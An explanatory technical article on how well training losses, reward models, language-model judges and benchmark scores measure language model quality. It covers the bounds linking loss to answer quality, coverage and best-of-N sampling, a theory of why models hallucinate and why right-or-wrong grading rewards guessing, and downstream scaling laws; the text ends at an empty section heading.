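# How reliable training losses and automated graders are as measures of language model quality

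## What losses and automated graders measure, and what evaluators want to know

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, by assigning a probability to every piece that could come next. Developers train these models in stages, and at each stage they need to know whether the newest version is better than the last. Having qualified people judge the answers is slow and expensive, and one training run can yield hundreds of intermediate versions, so developers rely on numbers that a computer can produce alone. The oldest is the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. Others come from *automated graders*, which are programs that score a model's answers.

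Evaluators usually want to know whether someone who knows the subject would judge the answers correct, useful and sound. That quality is the *target*. A *proxy* is a number that people compute instead because it is easier to obtain or always available.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

A *tokenizer* first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each position t in a text of T tokens, the model gives a probability to the token x_t that actually comes next, given all the tokens before it. The next-token cross-entropy loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

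$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A model that gave probability 1 to every token that occurred would have a loss of zero.

Take the sentence "Rain fell all night", cut into its four words. Suppose a model gives "Rain" a probability of 1/32 as an opening word, then "fell" 1/4, "all" 1/8 and "night" 1/2. The negative logarithms are 3.466, 1.386, 2.079 and 0.693, which add up to about 7.62 nats, so the loss is 1.91 nats per token. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss, here about 6.7: on average the model is as uncertain as if it had to pick among 6.7 equally likely tokens. *Bits per byte* spreads the same total over the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it. The formula, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible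 Evaluation of Language Models*, write it, amounts to

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

The sentence has 19 bytes, counting spaces, and the model spends 11 bits on it, which makes 0.58 bits per byte.

The loss measures how well the model's probabilities match the text that somebody wrote, mistakes included. It does not depend on whether the text is true. On text from a web forum where a misconception is common, a model lowers its loss by predicting the misconception.

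Dividing by the number of tokens also makes losses hard to compare between models with different tokenizers. If a second model's tokenizer cuts the same sentence into six pieces, and the model gives the whole sentence the same probability, 1/2048, its loss is 7.62 divided by 6, or 1.27 nats per token. That is a third lower than the first model's loss, and its perplexity is 3.6 instead of 6.7, even though the two models predicted the sentence equally well. Bits per byte avoids this particular problem, since both models score 0.58, and many researchers therefore describe it as independent of the tokenizer.

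Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, dispute that description. They consider untrained models that spread probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. The bits per byte of such a model are the number of tokens per byte times log₂ V. A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two effects do not cancel. The product is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, about 117,000 on Russian, and 504 on Hindi. With two tokenizers released by other researchers, both with 200,000 tokens, the untrained models differed by 0.88 bits per byte on English. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can at once give its best score only to the true distribution, give identical predictions identical scores, and give all untrained models the same score. Bits per byte meets the first two conditions but not the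 third. It is therefore a sound measure of how well a tokenizer and model together compress a text, but a difference in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers need not reflect a difference in what the models have learned.

Losses on different texts are also hard to compare, even for one model. Contracts full of stock clauses are more predictable than poetry, so a loss of 1.9 may be poor for contracts and excellent for poetry. A validation loss is an average over a chosen mixture of texts held out from training. *Byte Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses 18,523 documents that range from books and scientific papers to Reddit and program code. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language model fit, points out that frequent strings can dominate such an average and hide subtler differences on rarer ones. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) objects to using bits per byte to compare losses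 across languages, because the same content takes more bytes in some scripts than in others. The loss also depends on the measuring procedure. If an evaluator cuts long documents into separate chunks, the first tokens of each chunk have little context before them and are hard to predict, which favours models that take longer chunks.

Developers also compute the loss on reference answers to test questions, hoping to get closer to what evaluators want to know. Part of that loss has little to do with choosing the right answer. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on the correct answer, measured in bits, into one part for responding with any of the listed options, a second for picking the correct option among them, and a third for spelling it out. Accuracy depends only on the second part. For an untrained model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the loss on the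 correct answer averaged about 135 bits, of which about 95 came from the first part.

### What each stage of training optimises

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of current training because its makers published the data and intermediate versions along with the final models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training sequence. It begins with *pretraining*, which minimises next-token cross-entropy on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic documents and code. Two shorter stages follow, the first on more carefully selected text and the second on long documents.

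A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains it to follow them, using pairs of instructions and good responses. The loss is again cross-entropy, but developers typically compute it only over the response tokens, given the instruction. A low loss therefore means that the model gives high probability to the demonstrated responses, and a correct answer in different words can still have a high loss.

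*Preference training* starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. One way to use the pairs is to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score r. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that the chosen response wins depends on the difference between the scores:

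$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the human choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a reward of 2.0 does not correspond to any particular level of quality.

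A second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model. The DPO loss has the same form, but replaces r with how much the language model has raised the probability of each response since the start of this stage. The labels don't have to come from people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model reasons better. Nobody compared the individual pairs, so the label "chosen" is only a proxy for being the better response.

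In *reinforcement learning* the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model in this role is called the *policy*, written π. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the standard objective as the average of

$$r(x, y) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

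over prompts x and the policy's responses y. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref; KL divergence measures in nats how far one probability distribution is from another. Razin and colleagues separate r from an unknown ground-truth reward that developers would like to raise and cannot compute. The objective contains only the proxy.

The reward can come from a reward model or, where answers are checkable, from code. The language model Mellum 2 was trained with rewards from code. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in the data, which avoided the need for a reward model whose noise might have obscured the training signal. Olmo 3 uses both approaches, with programs checking mathematics, code and precise instructions and a language model scoring general chat.

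### The kinds of automated grader

Every automated grader has to handle correct answers that take many forms. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of evaluation, and add that the best tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are the very models being evaluated.

*Programmatic graders* narrow the task until code can check it. Unit tests run a program on fixed inputs, and an answer matcher compares a final number or option letter with the answer key. Reward models accept free text but reduce everything about it to one score. A *language model judge* is a general-purpose language model prompted to evaluate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison of the forms this prompt can take.

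The simplest judge scores one answer at a time. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a single integer from 1 to 10 to cover helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Such scores may miss small differences, and they can shift when the developer changes the judge model. A judge that compares two answers only has to pick the better one or declare a tie. Comparisons tend to be steadier, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, from 45 pairs for 10 models to 4,950 for 100.

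Evaluators can also give the judge a *reference answer* for comparison. Zheng and colleagues ran a small test of this on ten mathematics questions, with the answers presented in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgments under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference. Evaluators can instead supply a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points attached. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a judge marking exams with a rubric assigns points against predefined criteria and levels instead of rating overall quality. The quality of the score then depends heavily on the rubric.

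A single answer shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers, with a short explanation. A model writes a function that sorts the list in place and returns the element at the middle position, along with a fluent paragraph wrongly stating that this works for any list. The function can fail when the list has an even number of values, because the median is then the mean of the two middle ones. For the list 1, 2, 3, 10, it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The results below are invented, but none would be surprising.

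| Grader | What it receives | Result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The code, run on three lists of odd length | 3 of 3 passed | Lists of even length; the explanation |
| Reward model | The task and the answer | 2.0, against 0.5 for a correct one-line answer with no explanation | Whether the code works |
| Judge, one answer | The task and the answer | 8 out of 10 | Which fault cost two points |
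| Judge, two answers | The same, plus a rival that returns the mean | This answer wins | Whether either answer is correct |
| Judge with rubric | Criteria: orders the values, handles even lengths, explains the method | 2 of 3 points | Faults that no criterion mentions |
| Judge with reference | A solution that averages the two middle values | Incorrect | Whether the explanation has any value |

The same answer received verdicts ranging from full marks to failure. An experienced programmer would reject it because it mishandles even-length lists, and would probably also object that it sorts in place, which reorders the caller's list and can break other parts of a program. None of the six results reflects the sorting problem, though one more unit test or rubric line would have caught it.

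### Four uses of a proxy

Whether such flaws matter depends on what people do with the number.

The most familiar use is *ranking models*. A grader can rank models correctly even when its scores are far off, provided that they are off by about the same amount for every model. Suppose model A answers 60 percent of questions correctly, model B answers 70 percent, and a lenient grader adds 15 points to each. The scores are 75 and 85, which keeps the models in the right order. But if the leniency depends on style, and the grader adds 15 points for A's polished answers but only 2 for B's terse ones, A scores 75 and B scores 72, so the worse model ranks first. Developers rank training recipes in the same way, often on much smaller models than the one they mean to build, which requires the order to hold from small models to large ones as well. Ettinger and colleagues trained many models of 30 million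 parameters on different mixtures of data, measured each one's bits per byte on reference answers, and fitted a regression to find the mixture with the lowest predicted average.

*Estimating a level of quality* is more demanding than ranking models. A hospital that wants to know how often a model's answers are wrong learns little from a correct ranking. It needs to know how large the grader's error is. In the example above, the score of 75 is misleading even where the ranking is right.

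*Choosing checkpoints*, the saved versions of one model during training, is difficult because the true differences between them are small. The grader's errors are likely to be similar across checkpoints, since versions of the same model tend to share a style, but the scores are also noisy. On 500 questions, a pass rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, which can exceed the gap between neighbouring checkpoints. The highest of twenty noisy scores also tends to be inflated by chance. To measure this noise, Ettinger and colleagues evaluated the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. They dropped some benchmarks, including a yes-or-no test on which models usually swung between predicting the more common answer and the less common one. To make the final choice among fine-tuned versions, they considered both the scores and each candidate's answers to a set of informal "vibe-test"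 questions.

When a proxy serves as the training signal, the answers it scores are no longer independent of it. Training shifts the model towards whatever scores highly, including kinds of answer that nobody examined when building the grader. The three odd-length tests above may be adequate for a rough comparison of two programmers, but when used as a reward, they give the faulty median function as much credit as a correct one, thousands of times. If training continues long enough, the proxy score may keep rising while a more trusted score falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

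### Correlating and certifying

Evaluators often justify a proxy by showing that its scores correlate positively with quality across many models. To *certify* quality, they must support a stated bound on the target with a stated error rate. For example, they might certify that at least 75 percent of a model's answers to a given population of questions are correct, using a method that yields false statements of this kind at most 5 percent of the time.

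Even a perfect correlation between pass rate and accuracy across past models does not guarantee that a new model is accurate. If a grader passes every correct answer and half of the incorrect ones, a model that is right 80 percent of the time gets a pass rate of 90 percent, and one that is right 60 percent of the time gets 80 percent. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the pass rate overstates the accuracy of every imperfect model. If a new model makes more plausible errors and the grader passes 80 percent of them, the model can get a 90 percent pass rate while being right only half the time. To certify the new model's accuracy, an evaluator would need an upper bound on the share of its wrong answers that the grader passes, which the old correlation does not provide.

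Two measures can also correlate mainly because a third factor affects both. Schaeffer and Koyejo re-examined a loss measure whose proponents had supported it by citing its 0.989 correlation with bits per byte across their training runs. Most of that correlation came from a third factor, and it fell to 0.057 when that factor was removed.

### The target is noisy too

In practice, evaluators use human judgment to assess model quality. Because people disagree, quality may not be a fixed fact that is merely expensive to measure. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human preferences between chatbot answers more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans matched one another. This raw rate includes agreement by chance, which other measures correct for, and it reflects which answers people preferred, not which were correct.

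Disagreement between experts limits how accurate any grader can appear. Suppose each comparison has one right answer and two experts err independently and equally often. If they agree 80 percent of the time, each is right about 89 percent of the time. A flawless grader would then match a single expert in only about 89 percent of cases, and the other 11 percent would look like the grader's mistakes. Experts with similar training or habits of mind do not err independently, so they may agree often because they make the same errors.

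The form of the question changes human judgments as well. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes an experiment in which attorneys judged answers of different levels. Their pairwise comparisons recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, but their rubric scores barely recovered it, and the rubric raters agreed with one another only moderately. An evaluator with only the rubric scores might have concluded that the attorneys could hardly tell the answers apart.

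Examiners can disagree without any of them being wrong. The same review reports a study of the Thai bar exam in which three examiners split over how to mark an answer on a point that the grading regulation did not cover. Of 26 language model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible. Most of the judges did well when measured against the majority, but all of them missed part of the range of views that a competent examiner could hold. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the target is the majority's mark, the mark of a particular authority, or any mark that a competent examiner could defend. A grader that is reliable for one of these targets may be unreliable for another.

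## What can be proved about quality from a low loss

The cross-entropy loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the *excess loss*. The entropy is the loss that would remain even if the model assigned every continuation its true probability, and the excess loss comes from the model's inaccuracy. Summed over a whole response, the expected excess loss equals the KL divergence KL(π_D ‖ π̂), where π_D is the data distribution and π̂ is the trained model. A small enough divergence guarantees something about quality.

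### The guarantee for close imitators

Let q measure the quality of a response on a scale from 0 to 1, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Then

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[q]\,\right| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(\pi_D, \hat\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}$$

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of responses. The correct responses form one such set, so the model's and the data's shares of correct responses differ by at most TV. For finer grades of quality, the same reasoning applies to the set of responses above each grade. The second step uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard upper bound on TV in terms of KL divergence.

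The result is useful for very short answers. If a model answers each test question with a single option letter and its excess loss is 0.01 nats, the bound is the square root of 0.005, or about 0.07. So if 90 percent of the answers in the data are correct, at least about 83 percent of the model's are too.

But the divergence adds up over tokens. With the same excess of 0.01 nats per token, a response of 500 tokens has a KL divergence of 5 nats, and the bound becomes the square root of 2.5, or 1.58. Two qualities between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so the bound rules nothing out once a response reaches 200 tokens. For it to guarantee a gap of at most 0.05 over 500 tokens, the excess would have to be no more than 0.00001 nats per token. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead limits the gap to √(1 − e^(−KL)), which never exceeds 1, but at 5 nats it still allows a gap of 0.997.

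Evaluators also cannot observe the excess loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that in general nobody can estimate the KL divergence, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the data. The measured loss gives only a very loose upper limit on it. At 1.9 nats per token, the limit for 500 tokens is 950 nats. Comparing two models on the same text cancels the entropy, so an evaluator can learn that one model's excess is 0.02 nats lower than another's, but not whether that excess is 0.01 or 0.5. Developers can estimate the excess when a model is trained to imitate a second model, because they can compute the second model's probabilities directly.

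Even a model with zero excess loss would only be as good as its data. If 70 percent of the answers in the data are correct, a model that imitates the data perfectly gets 70 percent right, and only on prompts like those in the data.

### A low loss with useless answers

A weak bound need not mean that anything goes wrong, since a better proof might give a tighter one. In this case no better proof exists. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, describe a model that fits data almost perfectly and produces almost nothing but noise. They credit the argument to earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre and apply it to images, but it carries over to text. Start with an excellent model, and build a mixture that uses it for 1 percent of responses and random tokens for the other 99 percent:

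$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y) = 0.01\,\pi_{\text{good}}(y) + 0.99\,\pi_{\text{noise}}(y) \;\ge\; 0.01\,\pi_{\text{good}}(y)$$

Taking negative logarithms shows that the mixture's loss on any response exceeds the good model's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, which is 0.009 nats per token over 500 tokens. If the good model matches the data exactly and always answers correctly, the mixture answers correctly about 1 percent of the time, yet its KL divergence is below the 5 nats of the earlier example. A model that writes noise half the time has a loss at most ln 2 higher than the good model's, or 0.0014 nats per token over the same length, which is too small to see in a loss reported to two decimals.

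The mixture still has a low loss because evaluators compute the loss on real text. Suppose the noise is drawn evenly from 50,000 tokens, and the good model gives the first real token a probability of one in ten. That token is then 5,000 times as likely under the good model as under the noise. After that token, the mixture puts about 98 percent of its weight on the good model, so it predicts the rest of the text well. When the mixture generates its own text, however, it nearly always starts with noise and continues with noise.

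Theis and colleagues use the same reasoning to defend the loss for some purposes. If the task is to fill in the missing part of a real image, the visible part selects the good component of the mixture, so the result is fine. A prompt does the same for a language model if the noise component also generates prompts, since a real prompt then rules that component out. But one can also build a separate mixture for each prompt, in which 99 percent of responses are noise. The loss on the response tokens, which supervised fine-tuning minimises, still rises by at most 4.6 nats.

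A model can also produce good outputs and still have a very high loss. A lookup table that stores enough training images will produce convincing pictures but fit unseen images badly. A language model that answers every question correctly, but always in one fixed wording per question, has an infinite loss if any reference answer is worded differently.

One objection is that training does not produce such models, because dropping the noise would lower the loss and a network could easily learn to do so. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and others that supports this objection. People in the experiment more often mistook generated image patches for real ones when the model had a better likelihood. But the patches were small, and every model had been optimised for likelihood. Theis and colleagues warn that the correlation may disappear among models trained on other objectives.

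The objection shows that the construction is a poor guide to how ordinary low-loss models behave, but a low loss still does not prove quality by itself. Anyone who infers quality from loss must assume something about how the model reached that loss, and only measured relations between loss and task scores can support that assumption. Preference training and reinforcement learning change the objective, so evidence from pretrained models may not apply to models that are then trained with these methods. The calculation also holds if the bad component writes fluent wrong answers instead of noise. The penalty would still be at most 4.6 nats, and the model would look much more like a real one.

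### What a low loss does promise: coverage

Even the noise mixture gives a good answer once in a hundred tries. That matters to a developer who can draw many responses and has a way to recognise a good one. *Best-of-N sampling* does exactly this: the model writes N responses to a prompt, and a grader picks the one with the highest reward. Chen and colleagues show that a low loss can tell us something about success under this procedure, through what they call the *coverage profile*:

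$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

with x a random prompt. It is the share of the data's responses that the model produces at most 1/N times as often as the data do. Despite the name, a lower value is better. If the data contain a certain proof with probability 0.2 and the model writes it with probability 0.001, the ratio is 200. The model misses this proof at N = 100 and covers it at N = 1,000. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, while the coverage profile counts how often the ratio is very large.

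Good coverage is enough for best-of-N to work. Let M be the level at which coverage is measured. If the profile at M is at most one half, and N is at least 2M ln(1/ε), then best-of-N falls short of the distribution it is compared with by no more than the profile at M plus ε. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this takes 922 samples. If the profile at that level is 0.05, meaning that the model misses 5 percent of good responses, best-of-922 comes within 6 percentage points of the comparison. The same approach works when only a tenth of the responses in the data are correct, but M must be about ten times as large.

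Good coverage is necessary only in a narrower sense. For any model and any N of at least 2, Chen and colleagues construct a task on which best-of-N falls short by at least half of Cov_2N. The task rewards exactly the responses that the model undercovers, so N draws from the model find a rewarded response at most half as often as one draw from the comparison distribution does. On an actual task, a model with a poor coverage profile might still do well by reaching the right answer in words that the data rarely use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this for reasoning problems, where covering the final answers is enough if the reasoning behind them doesn't matter.

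The link from loss to coverage is a simple inequality. For N of at least e,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\ln(N/e)}$$

At a KL divergence of 5 nats, where Pinsker's inequality was uninformative, this limit is 5/5.9, or 0.85, for a thousand samples and 0.39 for a million. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 7 × 10⁴³ samples. The limit also gets worse with length, because the divergence of whole responses generally grows with the number of tokens. At 2,000 tokens and the same excess per token, the divergence is 20 nats, and the limit for a million samples is above 1 and therefore uninformative. Chen and colleagues also prove that this growth can be unavoidable. In a simple class of models, for any procedure that picks a member of the class from n examples, there is a data distribution for which the divergence is at least H/(4n) with probability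 at least 0.25, where H is the length.

Chen and colleagues' main result is that coverage can be good even when the KL divergence is enormous. For example, suppose a coin lands heads once in a thousand tosses, and a model learns its bias from 500 tosses. There is about a 61 percent chance that the data contain no heads. The model then assigns heads zero probability, which makes its KL divergence infinite. But heads are the only outcome it fails to cover, and they make up 0.1 percent of outcomes. Chen and colleagues extend this to a bound on coverage for models that maximise the likelihood of their training data. The bound does not depend explicitly on length, and part of it shrinks as N grows.

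#### The graph-reasoning experiment

To test whether loss and coverage diverge in practice, Chen and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers to write out a path through a graph, given a list of its connections, a start and a destination. Between the start and destination were eight layers of four nodes each. In six of the layers only one node led onward, and in the other two layers two nodes did, so each graph had four valid paths. The training data always used one of the four, chosen by a rule about odd and even node numbers. One rule applied in 90 percent of the fine-tuning graphs, and the opposite rule applied in the other 10 percent. The prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn during fine-tuning.

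During fine-tuning, the KL divergence kept improving, while coverage improved at first and then got worse. Early on, the model had learned both rules about equally well. It then reduced its loss further by favouring the common rule at the expense of the rare one. Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence and coverage predicted a checkpoint's best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for large N.

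In a simplified version with two candidate paths, the data follow one path 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. A model that gives each path a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that choice, while a model that matches the true frequencies has a loss of 0.33. Matching the frequencies raises the chance that a single attempt agrees with the data from 50 to 82 percent, but it lowers the chance that at least one of eight attempts does from 99.6 to 95.7 percent. The model with the lower loss is therefore better for a user who reads one answer, but worse for someone who plans to sample many answers and check them, or to start reinforcement learning from it. Pass rates over many samples are a better guide than loss when choosing a model for reinforcement learning.

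In a second experiment, the paths had 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, and a small part of the data was too hard to learn. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but coverage did not change. Both experiments used artificial tasks designed to produce these effects, so they show that the effects can occur in a trained network, but not how common they are in large language models.

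#### What the theorems assume

The length-free bound assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails and maximum likelihood selects the worse of two models, even though the other covers the data completely. The bound also applies to the model with the highest likelihood on its training data, which a training run may not find. They prove that coverage can worsen with length under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model a little after each batch of examples. Rescaling the updates removes this problem in the simplified models they study. The theory also assumes that prompts in use follow the same distribution as prompts in training, and that the data include good responses to the task.

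Best-of-N in these theorems also selects by the true reward. With a flawed grader, the N responses may include a good one, but the grader may score a bad one higher. The coverage profile, like the KL divergence, depends on the unknown probabilities of the data, so evaluators cannot measure it directly, but they can compare checkpoints. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares each checkpoint with every other and counts the held-out responses to which the other gives at least N times as much probability. The winner is the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, this found better starting points for best-of-N than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

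### Why fitting true text yields false statements

A language model with a low loss can still produce *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary pretraining leads to hallucinations even when every training document is true. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

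Suppose a training document gives a person's birthday, which the model has no way of knowing. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, its loss on the date is ln 365, or 5.9 nats. If it instead puts 99 percent on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over the days, the loss rises to 10.5 nats. The even spread therefore gives a lower loss, but a model that answers by sampling from it is wrong 364 times out of 365. One such birthday in a 500-token article adds only about 0.012 nats per token to the excess loss.

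Kalai and colleagues make this general by relating the writing of true statements to the recognition of them. They divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then imagine a test made up half of valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half of randomly chosen errors. The language model takes the test as a classifier, accepting a statement if its probability is above 1/|E| and rejecting it otherwise. In the version without prompts, their result is

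$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate on the test} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where |V| and |E| are the sizes of the sets. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to accepted statements and the share of training text that they make up.

The proof bounds the model's errors in two groups, those the classifier accepts and those it rejects. Suppose the classifier accepts a share a of all errors. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes one of them with a probability of at least a. Suppose also that the valid statements it rejects make up a share r of the training text. A calibrated model must then give a total probability of r to all rejected statements, valid or not. The valid ones receive at most |V|/|E| of this, which is small, because there are at most |V| of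 them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors. The model therefore writes errors at a rate of at least a + r, less the two small terms. The classifier's error rate is (a + r)/2 on the test, where half the statements are valid and half are false.

Calibration connects the argument to the loss. If δ were not zero, scaling the probability of all accepted statements up or down would lower the cross-entropy. A model that has reached a minimum, and is flexible enough to make this adjustment, therefore has δ = 0. The objection to the noise mixture, that training would remove the fault, does not apply here because the fault results from training working as intended.

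For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues express the bound through the *singleton rate*, the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. It builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how likely the next observation is to be new from the share of observations seen only once. In their summary, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 percent wrong. The full theorem subtracts further terms from this bound. With a singleton rate of 20 percent, 364 possible wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18 percent for 100 million training examples and about 8 percent for one million.

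The theorem does not cover everything people call hallucination. The error rate on the test may be low for facts that appear often or follow a pattern, and the bound then requires few errors or none. Kalai and colleagues attribute some other mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to models that cannot represent the task well. The evidence for calibration is also weaker than the argument needs. Kalai and colleagues show that pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the theorem concerns the probabilities of whole statements at one particular threshold.

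*Innovation* (2026) objects that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala counts any statement the document distribution can produce as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it made a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper adds prompts and "I don't know" responses. It also avoids the problem with the earlier definition by allowing any division of statements into valid ones and errors, but someone else must still decide which statements are valid.

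The theorem allows for models that never hallucinate, such as a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know". However, the same inequality implies that a model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must be badly calibrated in the sense of δ, so it cannot be at a minimum of the pretraining loss. Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the paper, said in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that later training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero.

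### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In the second half of their argument, Kalai and colleagues try to explain why later training has not eliminated hallucinations. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Two models could each answer the same 600 of 1,000 questions correctly but differ on the other 400, where the first responds "I don't know" and the second guesses, getting 80 right. The first would score 60 percent and the second 68 percent, even though the second gave 320 false answers and the first gave none. A developer who chooses models by this score, or trains on it, will favour the one that guesses.

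Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model uses a rubric to score answers from 1 to 10, and an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer containing a false statement. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will not help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

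They propose stating a *confidence target* t in the instructions to each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (At t = 0.75 it is 3 points, although the paper prints 2.) At t = 0.5 the guessing model in the example falls from 680 points to 360, and the cautious one keeps its 600.

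The arithmetic shows that an incentive exists, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from it. Measuring that would require training the same model under both rules and comparing the results. A developer can also train on a reward that differs from the leaderboard's and accept a lower rank. Kalai and colleagues list several simplifications. Their scheme treats a trivial slip and a dangerous falsehood alike, and it doesn't account for partly hedged answers or questions back to the user. It also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. A model that has absorbed a common misconception from its training data, and is 95 percent sure of it, will state it at a confidence target of 0.9 just as it would on an ordinary exam.

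## Pretraining loss and task performance compared across many models

Loss and task scores may be correlated across the models that developers train, even though a low loss does not guarantee good answers. To find out, researchers train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, or collect models that others have released. They measure each model's validation loss on a fixed text and its score on a task, then plot the scores against the losses and fit a curve, called a *downstream scaling law*. They can test the curve by fitting it to only the smaller models and checking whether it predicts the scores of the larger ones.

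The appeal is that small models are cheap. An ordinary scaling law already predicts the loss from a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the usual form to models that saw each token once:

$$L = 1.35 + \frac{205}{N^{0.283}} + \frac{16{,}597}{D^{0.435}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 3.96. For 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, it gives 2.71.

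A second formula must then turn the loss into a task score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give the form that Samir Gadre and colleagues used in 2024:

$$y = a\,e^{c x} + b$$

Here y is the task score, x is the validation loss, and a, b and c are constants fitted separately for each task. (The paper's text calls x the perplexity, but a caption describes exponentiating the cross-entropy loss.) If c is negative, b is the score that very weak models approach, which is usually close to chance on a multiple-choice test. If a is 6, b is 0.25 and c is −1, the two models above would score 36 and 65 percent. At a loss of 2.0 the same curve predicts a score of 106 percent, so a curve that fits well within the range of the data can still predict impossible scores outside it.

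### One curve for many models

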